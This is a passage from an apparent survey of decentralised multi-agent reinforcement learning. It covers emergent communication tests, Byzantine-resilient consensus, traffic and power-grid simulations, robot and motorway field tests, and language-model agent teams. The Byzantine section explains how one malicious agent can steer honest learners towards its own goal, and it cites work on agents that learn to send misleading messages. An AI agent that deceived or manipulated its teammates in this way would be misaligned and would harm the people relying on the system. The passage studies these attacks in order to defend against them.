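In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on one-shot games with random payoffs that both agents could see. Each agent's messages came to predict its own next action, which is positive signalling, but in 89% of the games with two actions each, changing the message had almost no effect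 on the receiver.

They then replaced every message with a random one throughout training, so that messages couldn't help. The link between an agent's original messages and its actions was about as strong as before, at 0.198 compared with 0.202 on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The link arose because the same network layers produced both the action and the message. With separate networks, it fell to 0.028.

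A common test is to set all messages to zero after training and see whether the score drops. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), this lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 88.6% when agents saw the whole grid, and from 31.9% to 30.3% when they saw only part of it. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. Each condition would need about 12,000 test episodes for the 0.8-point drop to exceed two standard errors.

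A large drop in performance when messages are replaced with zeros can also mislead, because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a neural network may fail only because it was never trained on all-zero inputs, even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommend measuring how the receiver's action changes when one message replaces another. If agents with a channel get more reward than agents trained without one, that is also good evidence that they use it, though agents may use the channel and still get no more reward than they would from a learned convention.

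*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) has more convincing tests, in which agents must reach goals on a grid without colliding. In the simplest case, two agents meet at opposite ends of a narrow corridor and one has to wait. If each decides at random whether to wait, half the time they either collide or both wait. Three earlier methods did about as badly even though their agents exchanged messages, because each agent still made its final choice separately.

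In the new method, each agent starts with a random intended action, sends it to nearby agents along with a learned vector, and revises it over several rounds before moving. The share of valid outcomes rose with the number of rounds:

| Rounds before moving | Valid outcomes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83.7% |
| 4 | 94.8% |
| 8 | 99.6% |
| 12 | 99.9% |

Neither agent always went first, so the agents hadn't just learned a fixed convention. Exchanging random intentions gives neighbours something like the shared random seed that V-learning needs, without a broadcast. On larger maps with 80 to 256 agents, one round was too few, and most of the benefit came within the first four. Because each agent exchanges messages with only a few nearby agents, the method also solved tasks with over a million agents. Training was centralised. One shared network first imitated an expert planner and then learned from the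 whole team's results.

Vyaltsev and colleagues then altered the messages of trained agents in mazes. Removing the learned vector did little harm, but removing the intentions sharply lowered success in large teams. Sending only the first intention in every round lowered it about as much, so the agents relied on the revisions. Shuffling messages among agents also hurt, although the messages still resembled those the network had seen in training. These tests show what the trained agents depend on, but agents trained without intentions might have learned to coordinate in some other way.

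## Faulty and malicious agents: proofs and attack experiments

The convergence proofs for averaging assume that every agent sends the numbers the algorithm prescribes. A *Byzantine agent*, which has broken down or been taken over, may send anything, and one such agent is enough to make plain averaging fail.

### One agent that never updates

In the line of three agents that hold 3, 0 and 0, an agent 1 that ignores its neighbour and keeps sending 3 gradually drags the others to its own value:

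| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 3 | 2.96 | 2.94 |

If agent 1 held 1,000, the other two would end up at 1,000.

Agents that are also learning are slightly harder to take over, because they keep mixing in their own rewards. If agents 2 and 3 receive rewards of 0 at every step, they settle at 2.11 and 1.58 with a step size of 0.1, and at 2.86 and 2.78 with a step size of 0.01. The convergence proofs rely on step sizes that shrink to zero, and with those step sizes the faulty or malicious agent fully determines where the others settle.

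### Steering a network towards one agent's goal

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that the same thing happens to networked actor-critic learning. They studied the second algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, which uses a state-value critic and a learned reward model. A single adversary runs the same algorithm but skips the consensus step, and it can also replace its real rewards with invented ones.

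The proof first shows that all agents' parameters stay bounded. The adversary doesn't use its neighbours' estimates, so its critic and reward model converge as if it were learning alone. The disagreement between agents then shrinks to zero, so the honest agents' estimates converge to the adversary's. Their actors follow these estimates, so the whole team improves its policies for the adversary's objective, which the adversary sets by choosing its rewards.

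In the simulation, five agents moved on a 6-by-6 grid, and each lost reward for its distance from its own target and for collisions. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their targets when there was no adversary, but only the adversary did when there was one. The others had learned to maximise a reward that they could affect only by getting in the adversary's way. Their estimates of the team's reward still converged, though more slowly. The simulation tested one small task with every pair of agents linked, so the proof is stronger evidence.

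### Discarding extreme values

The standard defence is for each agent to *trim* what it receives before averaging. An agent that allows for up to $H$ Byzantine agents does the following at each step:

1. It sorts the values received from its neighbours.
2. Among those higher than its own, it discards the $H$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $H$.
3. Among those lower than its own, it discards the $H$ lowest in the same way.
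4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

An agent that discards the most extreme values it receives is unaffected by a false value of 1,000. A more plausible false value may remain, but then it falls between two honest values. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020) therefore treat any remaining false value as a weighted average of honest ones. The attacker can give some honest agents more influence than others, but it can't move the result outside the honest range.

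### Which graphs have enough links?

Trimming also throws away honest values. On the line of three agents with $H=1$, agent 1 discards the 0 from agent 2, and agent 2 discards the 3 from agent 1, so the agents stay at 3, 0 and 0 forever, even if all are honest.

The graph therefore needs spare links. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from LeBlanc and colleagues. A graph is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. Trimming against $H$ Byzantine agents requires a $(2H+1)$-robust graph. An agent discards at most $2H$ values, so if it has $2H+1$ neighbours outside its group, it keeps at least one value from outside.

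A construction in Lee and Panagou (2026), *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a five-agent graph that meets the condition for one Byzantine agent. Three of the agents are hubs, linked to one another and to both remaining agents, so the graph has nine of the ten possible links. Of any two groups with no members in common, at least one has no more than two members. If that group contains a hub, the hub has four neighbours, at least three of them outside the group. If it contains no hub, each member has all three hubs as neighbours outside the group. The graph is therefore 3-robust.

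Suppose the hubs hold 3, 0 and 0, the fourth agent holds 1, and the fifth is Byzantine and always sends 100. The average of the honest agents' values is 1. After one round of trimming and averaging, the honest agents hold 1.33, 1, 1 and 0.5, and they eventually agree on 1.11. If the attacker instead sends 3, the same value an honest hub holds, they agree on 1.25. The defence works in both cases, but the agreed value is slightly above the honest average.

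A network can have many links and still fail to reach agreement if they are in the wrong places. One example has two groups of four agents, with every pair inside a group linked and each agent linked to one partner in the other group. Every agent has four neighbours, and the network stays connected if any three agents drop out. But no agent has more than one neighbour outside its group, so the graph isn't even 2-robust. If every agent in one group starts at 0 and every agent in the other starts at 3, each agent discards its partner's value as an outlier and the groups never agree.

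A network can withstand one Byzantine agent only if every agent has at least three neighbours. This rules out lines, rings and ordinary grids, whose corner agents have only two. It is also hard to check whether a large network is robust enough. Lee and Panagou note that checking r-robustness is coNP-complete, so no known efficient method works for every graph.

### Trimming a critic

Trimming each of a critic's parameters separately can still let a Byzantine agent distort the honest agents' estimates. Figura, Lin and colleagues give an example with three honest agents whose rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. A Byzantine agent keeps sending the same two parameters. Each parameter passes the filter, but together they raise the honest agents' estimate of the mean reward in the first state above 3, which is more than any of them receives.

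Their remedy is to turn each neighbour's message into a single number before trimming. Let $\phi$ be the features of the current state, $\alpha$ the step size, $v^i$ agent $i$'s critic parameters before its update and $\tilde v^j$ the updated parameters that neighbour $j$ sends. Agent $i$ computes

$$\epsilon^{ij}=\frac{\phi^\top(\tilde v^j-v^i)}{\alpha\,\|\phi\|^2}$$

If the two agents agreed before the update, this is exactly the neighbour's temporal-difference error. The agent trims and averages these errors, then uses the result to update its own critic. An attacker can still send any parameters, but at each step those parameters affect the agent's critic only through one number per neighbour.

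The theorem allows for up to $H$ Byzantine agents in a $(2H+1)$-robust network, provided the attackers' policies eventually settle down. The honest agents then agree with probability one, and their policies end up in a neighbourhood of a local optimum for the honest team. Trimming protects only the estimates, so the attackers can still block a corridor or cause a crash, and the honest agents don't learn what they could have achieved without them.

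They tested a neural-network version on a similar grid with five agents and five random seeds, against three kinds of attacker. A greedy agent ignored the others' messages, a faulty one sent constant parameters, and a strategic one had full information about the problem and tried to minimise the team's reward. Without trimming, the honest agents did badly against all three. With $H=1$, they learned near-optimal policies in every case, even though the attackers kept changing their behaviour. Trimming barely reduced performance when all the agents were honest.

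### Honest agents that look like outliers

That last result depends on how much the agents' rewards differ. Suppose five honest agents, all linked to one another, hold the values 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and use $H=1$. The four agents at 0 discard the first agent's value every time, while the first agent moves towards theirs. They all end up at 0 instead of the average, 0.6, so the team ignores the first agent's interests even without an attack.

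Wu and colleagues put a bound on this loss for *policy evaluation*, where agents estimate the value of a fixed policy. The honest agents reach agreement, but a squared error remains that is at most proportional to

$$\delta^2\left(\frac{N}{m}-1\right)$$

Here $\delta^2$ measures how much the honest agents' rewards vary, $N$ is the number of honest agents, and $m$ is the smallest number of values, including its own, that any of them averages after trimming. Doubling the differences between rewards quadruples the bound. Suppose there are 100 honest agents and one Byzantine agent, and each honest agent trims one value at each end. If every agent is linked to every other, the bracket is 0.01. If each has only eight neighbours, it is 13.3, which makes the bound about 1,300 times as large.

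If all honest agents have the same reward, the error disappears. Figura, Lin and colleagues find the same for their critics, and conclude that attacks on the messages can't harm learning in this case. But honest agents with the same reward that see the global state could each learn the critic alone, so the guarantee has no error only where the agents hardly need to communicate.

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* that no filter, however clever, can avoid the loss. Suppose four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one of them may be Byzantine. The honest agents' average reward is 3 if agent 1 is Byzantine and 2 if agent 4 is. If the Byzantine agent follows the algorithm perfectly in both cases, agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages either way, so they compute the same answer,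 which must be wrong in at least one case. Adding links doesn't help, because the argument already lets every agent communicate with every other.

This result matters in practice, even though the Byzantine agent in the proof does nothing wrong. An agent that makes up its rewards but otherwise follows the algorithm is just as hard to tell from an honest one.

Hairi and colleagues also show that if up to $f$ agents may be Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee that more than $h - f$ of the $h$ honest agents influence the result. With seven honest agents and three Byzantine ones, the guarantee can cover at most four honest agents.

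### When only the links are corrupt

Exact recovery is possible against a weaker attacker. Lee and Panagou assume that all agents are honest and that someone can alter or drop up to $F$ transmissions per step. Their agents cross-check messages instead of trimming them:

1. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours.
2. Each agent relays what it received to its own neighbours.
3. An agent accepts another's parameters only if it holds at least $r-F$ identical copies, where $r$ is the number of separate routes that the design relies on.

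In the five-agent graph with three hubs, every pair of agents has at least three routes of one or two hops. With $F=1$ and $r=3$, an agent needs two matching copies to accept a message. The attacker can corrupt only one copy, so at least two true copies arrive and a forged copy has no match.

Cross-checking also makes acceptance mutual. Under trimming, agent A may keep agent B's value while B discards A's, which breaks the balance of weights that averaging needs to reach the true mean. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the method, identifies this as a source of bias in trimming. With cross-checking, the critics converge to the same limits as without an attack, however the attacker behaves. A program can also check quickly whether a graph is suitable for the method.

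The method can't detect an agent that sends false values for its own parameters, because all copies of those values match. Relaying also adds traffic, which can grow with the square of an agent's number of neighbours. In a simulation where ten agents had to form a circle, the method matched the reward of learners that were not attacked, while trimming and the projection method ended with lower rewards. But the network for $F=2$ had five hubs linked to every other agent, which gave it at least 35 of the 45 possible links. With most agents directly linked, this setup is close to having a central coordinator.

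### Misleading learned messages

Honest agents that average their values are aiming for a common number, but learned messages have no common target, because agents that see different things should send different vectors. If only one agent sees an enemy, its vector may be the most unusual in the team, and trimming would remove it.

An attacker can also exploit attention. Suppose an agent's neighbour sees an enemy and sends a warning vector that scores 2, while the agent's own vector scores 0. If a second neighbour finds a misleading vector that scores 6, that vector receives 98% of the weight and the warning receives under 2%. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) studies how a self-interested agent can learn to send misleading messages through training, without being programmed to do so.

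One possible response is to detect the attackers. *BARD-MARL* (2026) tests detectors on traffic signals that use learned communication. After training, 10%, 20% or 30% of the signals turn Byzantine. Some always show the same phase, some report inverted queues, some add random noise to their readings, and some coordinate on one phase. The detectors rank the signals by suspicion and flag as many as there are attackers, using the true fraction, which a real operator wouldn't know. In a healthy network, a detector set to flag 10% of signals would flag honest ones. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to future work. Ranking every signal also requires gathering evidence from the whole network in one place.

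### Is a network without a centre more robust?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, among others, argue that a central controller is an obvious target for attackers. The argument is good for failures in which a machine stops communicating. Losing the controller stops the whole system, whereas a network that loses one agent can continue if the remaining agents stay connected.

Plain averaging copes worse than a central controller with machines that keep sending wrong values, because any one agent can take over the team. If each machine has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, a single controller is compromised 1% of the time, but at least one of 100 agents is compromised 63% of the time. A lying agent also has less power over an honest controller than over a team that uses plain averaging. If the controller knows that rewards lie between 0 and 3, one false report among 100 shifts the average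 by at most 0.03. Hairi and colleagues also point out that a Byzantine agent in a network can send different information to each neighbour, while a server receives only one report from it.

Trimming narrows this difference where the graph is dense enough and rewards are similar, but it doesn't help agents notice that something has gone wrong. Disagreement is the natural warning sign in a network, but agents can still agree closely after a successful attack. Hairi and colleagues tested several defences with ten agents, two of them malicious. In one defence, called Krum, an agent adopts whichever received parameters lie closest to the others. With Krum, the honest agents stayed in close agreement under all three attacks while their value estimates became badly wrong.

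In the grid simulation of Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, four of the five agents did badly, which anyone who could see all the rewards would have noticed. Each honest agent saw only its own reward, and it couldn't conclude from a low reward that there was an attack, because cooperating agents sometimes have to give up reward for the good of the team.

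## Simulated infrastructure and field tests with robots and vehicles

Simulated roads and power grids test learners on larger networks than most benchmarks do. A road network can have dozens of junctions, and a queue at one may take several minutes to affect another across town. But a simulator can give the agents data that would not be available at a real junction.

### Traffic signals

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave each junction its own actor and critic. Every five seconds, a junction picks one of its combinations of red and green lights. For each incoming lane, it measures how many vehicles are within 50 metres and how long the first one has waited. Its neighbours send it their measurements and the probabilities with which they chose their last actions. Traffic changes little in five seconds, so these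 probabilities help a junction predict what its neighbours will do next.

A junction that learned only from its own queues would push traffic onto its neighbours. If it learned from the whole city's reward, it would struggle to pick out its own effect. The junctions therefore use a compromise:

$$\tilde r_i=\sum_j \alpha^{d(i,j)}\,r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is minus the total queue length at junction $j$ (with a waiting-time term in one of the two tests), and $d(i,j)$ is the number of hops between junctions $i$ and $j$. With $\alpha=0.75$, a queue one hop away counts for 75% and one eight hops away for 10%.

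They tested this method, MA2C, on an invented grid of 25 junctions and on a map of Monaco with 30. They compared it with the same learner without the neighbours' probabilities and the distance weighting, with two kinds of independent Q-learning, and with a greedy rule that gives green to the lanes with the most approaching vehicles. The Monaco results were:

| Controller | Average queue (vehicles) | Junction delay (seconds per vehicle) | Trip delay (seconds) |
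|---|---|---|---|
| MA2C | 0.29 | 23.5 | 114 |
| Greedy rule | 0.51 | 65.5 | 144 |
| MA2C without the two additions | 0.52 | 60.7 | 165 |
| Q-learning, linear | 1.19 | 100.3 | 207 |
| Q-learning, neural network | 1.57 | 127.0 | 360 |

The greedy rule needs no training, yet it produced a lower trip delay than every learner except MA2C. The comparison also leaves out SCOOT and SCATS, adaptive signal systems that, according to Chu and colleagues, hundreds of cities already use. The results therefore don't show that a city would gain by switching to MA2C.

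Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, let agents learn part of what they send. In their protocol, NeurComm, each agent sends its neighbours its state, its last action probabilities and a memory vector. The receiver encodes these separately and concatenates the results, whereas CommNet averages messages. The memory vector contains traces of earlier messages, so information spreads across the network. Data from a junction $d$ hops away arrive $d-1$ steps late, which amounts to 35 seconds between opposite corners of the 25-junction grid.

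They tested NeurComm on that grid, on 28 junctions in Monaco, and on a line of eight cars that had to keep a steady speed and distance. Every method could use only neighbourhood data when acting. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Grid | Monaco | Cars, catching up | Cars, slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurComm | −136.1 | −226.3 | −94.6 | −934.7 |
| CommNet | −165.1 | −263.0 | −95.6 | −950.8 |
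| DIAL | −214.4 | −339.4 | −246.4 | −1,112 |
| Neighbours' action probabilities only | −155.9 | −359.4 | −57.8 | −697.9 |
| Independent actor-critic | −160.2 | −369.7 | −261.7 | −2,209 |
| Critic averaging | −187.5 | −528.9 | −419.7 | −1,038 |

NeurComm outperformed independent learners by 15% on the regular grid and by 39% in Monaco, where the junctions differ from one another. In the car tasks, agents that received only their neighbours' action probabilities did best. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in simple tasks that need quick reactions.

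Critic averaging, the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, came last on Monaco. Its convergence proof assumes that all critics receive the same global state. Here they received different local observations, so one set of averaged parameters may have suited none of them.

In Monaco, the learned messages also led agents to block short roads at the edge of the network. This kept cars off the other streets and added only slightly to the queues, which stayed short, but delays rose quickly. The reward counted only queues, so it did not penalize the delays.

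In both studies, junctions act on their own data and their neighbours' messages, but training is only partly decentralised. Each junction updates its own networks, but the simulator collects the rewards for these updates from the whole city, instantly and without error. In NeurComm, gradients also flow back through the messages, so each agent learns to send messages that help the others.

### Learning from predicted experience

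Agents that need less experience would be easier to train outside a simulator. In Du, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems*, each agent learns to predict its own surroundings and then practises on the predictions:

1. It acts in the environment and stores what happens.
2. It trains a small neural network to predict its next state and reward from its action and the states of nearby agents.
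3. Starting from a state it recently visited, it predicts 25 steps ahead. At every step it sends its prediction to its neighbours, which need it for their own next prediction.
4. It improves its policy with PPO on the predicted experience. Its critic covers agents up to three hops away, in line with the truncated Q-functions of Qu and colleagues.

The predictions are short because errors compound. An error that grows by 5% per step is 3.4 times as large after 25 steps and 131 times as large after 100.

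On four driving tasks with 8 to 22 cars, agents that used predictions learned within about 100,000 steps, much faster than the same agents without them. If the cars act ten times a second, as in the NeurComm tests, that is less than three hours of driving. Using a central critic didn't give better results. The method also needed much less data than competing methods on a grid of 25 traffic signals. In the two tasks that compared different ranges, prediction worked best with data from three hops away. At longer ranges, the small networks had too many inputs to fit.

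The 2022 method assumes that the environment splits into separate local parts, which Du and colleagues concede may not hold in practice. A news release from Peking University (2024) describes a successor with a more general model, which Ma and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Efficient and scalable reinforcement learning for large-scale network control*. The newer method scales to simulated traffic networks and power grids with hundreds of agents. Each traffic signal still receives data only from adjacent junctions, but distant jams affect the traffic at those junctions, so the signal can infer some of what is happening elsewhere.

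Training and acting are both decentralised in this line of work. Training still requires considerable communication, since one 25-step prediction takes about 25 rounds of messages, all of which the simulator delivers instantly.

### Power grids and wireless networks

Solar panels and other small generators make a grid's voltage fluctuate quickly, and their inverters can help correct these fluctuations. *A Scalable Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2023) attributes the difficulty of training agents for many generators to the central critic, whose inputs include every generator's observations and actions.

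Limiting a critic to nearby agents works only if distant agents have little effect. In *Transformer-Based Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) object that this assumption misses effects such as cascading power failures. When one line fails, its load shifts to others almost at once, and a distant line may fail next.

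Agents can learn which nearby variables matter instead of including everything within a fixed number of hops. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose this for traffic, power and wireless networks, and prove that each agent can identify the smallest relevant set. Their method reduces the inputs but still relies on influence being local.

In the 2025 wireless study by Oh and colleagues, covered in the section on averaging, devices need one another's packet counts and rewards. Outside a simulator, they would have to send these counts over the channel they are trying to keep clear.

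Emulators are more realistic than ordinary simulators because they run real network software over virtual links. *Adaptive SDN Autoscaling via Generalizable Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning With EAGLE* describes agents that add or remove network capacity as demand changes. The agents cut data transfer time by up to 40% and power use by up to 15%. The researchers also used Fabric, a large physical testbed, to test how well the trained agents cope with new networks.

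### Patrols without messages

Rogalski and Welikala's agents exchange nothing while learning or acting. Four of them patrol a simulated network of 50, 100 or 200 sites, about 16% of which are targets. A target's uncertainty rises by 1 at each step when no agent is there and falls by 1 when one is. Each agent observes only its own site and the adjacent ones. It keeps a map of what it last saw, and a neural network predicts the uncertainty at each site. A safety rule then blocks moves to sites whose predicted uncertainty is more than 10% below the highest.

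| Method | Average total uncertainty | Longest time without a visit (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule with full knowledge | 1,128 | 277 |
| Decentralised learners | 1,736 | 1,177 |
| Central learner | 2,357 | 322 |
| Random moves | 3,006 | 5,001 (the maximum) |

The decentralised learners had 26% less uncertainty than the central one, but they neglected some sites for nearly four times as long, which would be a serious flaw in a surveillance system. The comparison is also weak because the central learner ran with only one random seed, and the standard deviations of about 900 and 1,100 exceed the 620-point difference.

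The decentralised agents' uncertainty rose to 3,006 without the hand-written safety rule, the same as with random moves, but only to 1,770 without the predicting network. The rule therefore seems to account for most of their performance. Rogalski and Welikala don't mention such a rule when they describe the central learner, so the rule may also explain the decentralised agents' lead over it.

The simulator also shows agents the true uncertainty at adjacent sites, which depends on when other agents last visited. A real drone would know this only if the other drones had left a record there.

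The simulated studies differ in how much they decentralise:

| Study | Training | Acting | What the simulator provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, 2019 | Separate learners, rewards from the whole city | Own and neighbours' data | Exact queues and instant rewards from every junction |
| Chu and colleagues, 2020 | The same, with gradients through messages | Own data and learned messages | The same, with no lost messages |
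| Du and colleagues | Decentralised, with data from up to three hops away | Own and neighbours' data | Instant, reliable exchange of predictions |
| Oh and colleagues | Decentralised, with shared rewards | Each device decides for itself | The number of packets waiting at every device |
| Rogalski and Welikala | Decentralised, no messages | No messages | True uncertainty at adjacent sites |

### Five robots and a narrow gap

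In *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021) measured how much performance a learned policy loses on real robots. Five wheeled robots had to pass through a gap in a wall and regroup on the other side. Each robot knew its own position and goal but couldn't sense the others, so it depended on one round of graph neural network messages. The researchers trained the policy in simulation, then moved it to the robots in stages, with 192 runs per stage. A run succeeded if all the robots reached their goals without a collision.

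| Where the policy ran | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| Real robots, one central program | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| Real robots, separate programs on one computer | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
| On the robots, radio through a router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
| On the robots, direct radio | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

Moving to real robots lowered success by 5.7 points, and running the agents' programs out of step lowered it by another 4.2. Putting the programs on the robots and linking them by direct radio lowered it by 15.6 more, over half of the total drop. The router made things worse, probably because the robots' messages competed with other traffic on the same channel.

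In separate radio tests with default settings and 200 messages a second, only 44% of messages arrived. With the best settings, about 84% arrived within 20 milliseconds and the rest were lost. In simulation, delaying messages lowered the success rate much more than it slowed the robots, which suggests that late messages caused many of the collisions.

Even in the final stage, the robots weren't fully independent, because an external tracking system supplied their positions. They were also trained centrally. Similarly, the robots in *A Scalable Multi-Robot Framework for Decentralized and Asynchronous Perception-Action-Communication Loops* (2023) act on local data but learn by imitating a central controller.

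### A hundred cars in Nashville

In November 2022, researchers put learned speed controllers in 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville to reduce stop-and-go waves. These waves form when drivers brake slightly harder than the car in front, so a small slowdown grows as it travels backwards through traffic. A car that keeps a larger gap and a steadier speed can absorb some of the slowdown.

Researchers had already shown on a ring road that one automated car can smooth out a traffic wave. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the car, driving among 20 others, reduced fuel consumption by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. The wave returned when the car went back to human driving. This is strong evidence that the controller caused the improvement, since the cars and the road stayed the same. On an open motorway, however, other drivers can change lanes and cut into the gap ahead of the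 automated car.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang et al., 2024) describes the Nashville test as scaling up single-agent algorithms. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller for the same road that learned as a single agent from recorded traffic and used information about traffic further ahead, which a car can't sense for itself. The test therefore shows that many cars can act on a learned policy in real traffic, but not that they can learn together.

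*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, reports results that suggest energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. The road as a whole may not have saved as much. Traffic also varies from day to day, and researchers can't repeat the same morning without the controlled cars to check the estimate.

### Speed limits on the same motorway

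A second learned system started operating on Interstate 24 on 8 March 2024. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its 67 agents, each setting the speed limit on one overhead sign. The signs cover 17 miles in each direction. Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph based on the traffic's speed and density at its own sign and the next one upstream. It also uses the limit chosen at the next sign downstream, so warnings of a jam can pass from sign to sign towards approaching drivers.

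The researchers trained eight agents with MAPPO and shared parameters on a simulated seven-mile stretch of road, then used the same policy for every sign. Each agent needs only local data, but the policy was trained on a central computer, and one program connected to the traffic management centre computes all the speed limits in sequence.

Fixed rules restrict what the agents can do. A mask prevents any limit from exceeding the next one downstream by more than 10 mph. Three further safety guards keep limits close to actual speeds, enforce each section's maximum, and remove isolated high limits between lower ones. How often the policy's choice took effect without correction by a guard depends on what one counts:

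| | All signs | Without ten signs that have lower maximum limits |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.3% | 93.1% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.3% | 86.6% |

The headline 98% figure comes from the most favourable of these cases and includes choices that the mask had already restricted. It also measures only how often the guards stayed inactive, not whether drivers were safer or arrived sooner. Zhang and colleagues leave those questions to later work. They found that real traffic data differed more from the simulator's data than one real day's data differed from another's, but the guards still rarely intervened outside peak hours.

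### Why these systems don't learn in the field

None of the field systems described here trained without a coordinator. The robots and speed signs learned centrally in simulation, and the Nashville cars used single-agent methods. Chu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that learning during operation is uncommon because of concerns about safety and efficiency. Operators prefer to train a policy offline, test it extensively and then monitor it to see whether it needs retraining.

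One reason is that learning takes a long time. In both traffic-signal studies, the agents trained for a million steps of five seconds each, or about 1,400 rush hours. At one rush hour a day, that would take almost four years, and drivers would face badly timed signals for much of that time. Learning from predicted experience could shorten the training, but the predictions would be poor at first.

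Exploration is also dangerous. The agents controlling the 67 speed signs make about 193,000 decisions a day, so if they chose at random 1% of the time, drivers would see about 1,900 random limits a day. A sudden 30 mph limit in fast traffic could cause the rear-end collisions the signs are meant to prevent. The safety guards would block many of these random choices, but then the agents couldn't learn from them.

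Operators can safely run a policy on live data without displaying its choices, as Zhang and colleagues did before their launch. This shows which speed limits the agents would have set, but not how drivers would have responded, so it provides no rewards for untried actions.

Decentralised learning makes approval even harder because a test covers only the policies the agents have at the time. If each sign kept learning from its own data, the 67 policies would diverge, and two signs that worked well together during the test might later set conflicting limits. Someone would have to keep testing the whole system, which would require data from every sign.

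Data networks are a more promising place to start, because a router that tries a slow route usually delays only a few packets. Even so, Boyan and Littman found that routing packets randomly to explore lengthened the queues for other traffic.

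## Networks of language-model agents

Software agents built on large language models can also work in teams without a coordinator. Each agent reads its instructions and any new messages, writes text, and may use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. The terms for routers and robots fit these teams fairly well. An agent's private context, the text it has read and written so far, is its history of observations and actions. The communication graph shows which agents may write to which. *LangMARL* (2026) models such a team as a Dec-POMDP with one shared reward. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues find in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) that many advantages and difficulties of distributed computing recur in these teams.

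The interaction graph is easy to overlook when agents work on one shared program, because their edits can affect each other even if the agents never communicate. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives the example of a shop's software that must apply a discount once. One agent adds the discount to the pricing module, another adds it to the checkout module, and a third repairs the receipts. Applied separately, these edits improve the program's score by 2, 2 and 1, but all three together improve it by only 1 because customers get the discount twice. The first two agents are therefore neighbours on the interaction graph.

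The fit is worse in other respects. Agents in a team often share one base model, much like learners that share parameters, and this helps them guess one another's choices. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a finding by Hayler and colleagues that leading agents coordinate well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. Messages are also open-ended, so agents that write text first have to agree on what to tell each other, whereas a message in Q-routing is always an estimate of the remaining travel time. Most of these agents also don't learn in the sense used so far, because their parameters stay fixed and they adapt only through the text in their context.

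### Old problems from distributed computing

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, gave such agents five classic problems on graphs of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each agent knows its neighbours' names and the size of the team. In every round all agents write to their neighbours at once, and the messages arrive in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives a final answer. A run counts as solved only if all the answers fit together. The scores cover all three sizes:

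| Task | Goal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | No agent picks the same group as a neighbour | 62% | 58% | 32% |
| Vertex cover | Every link has a coordinator at one end, and no coordinator is superfluous | 73% | 40% | 16% |
| Matching | Neighbours pair up until no two unpaired agents share a link | 75% | 55% | 36% |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent answers that it is the leader | 89% | 96% | 69% |
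| Consensus | All agents pick the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 85% |

Consensus is easier when the agents have no initial values, as here, because copies of one model that all favour 1 could pass without reading any messages. In leader election, one agent has to answer differently from the rest. If each of 16 agents independently claimed the lead with probability 1/16, exactly one would do so only 38% of the time. A rule such as "the first name in alphabetical order leads" solves the problem, but the agents have to agree on the rule and collect the names.

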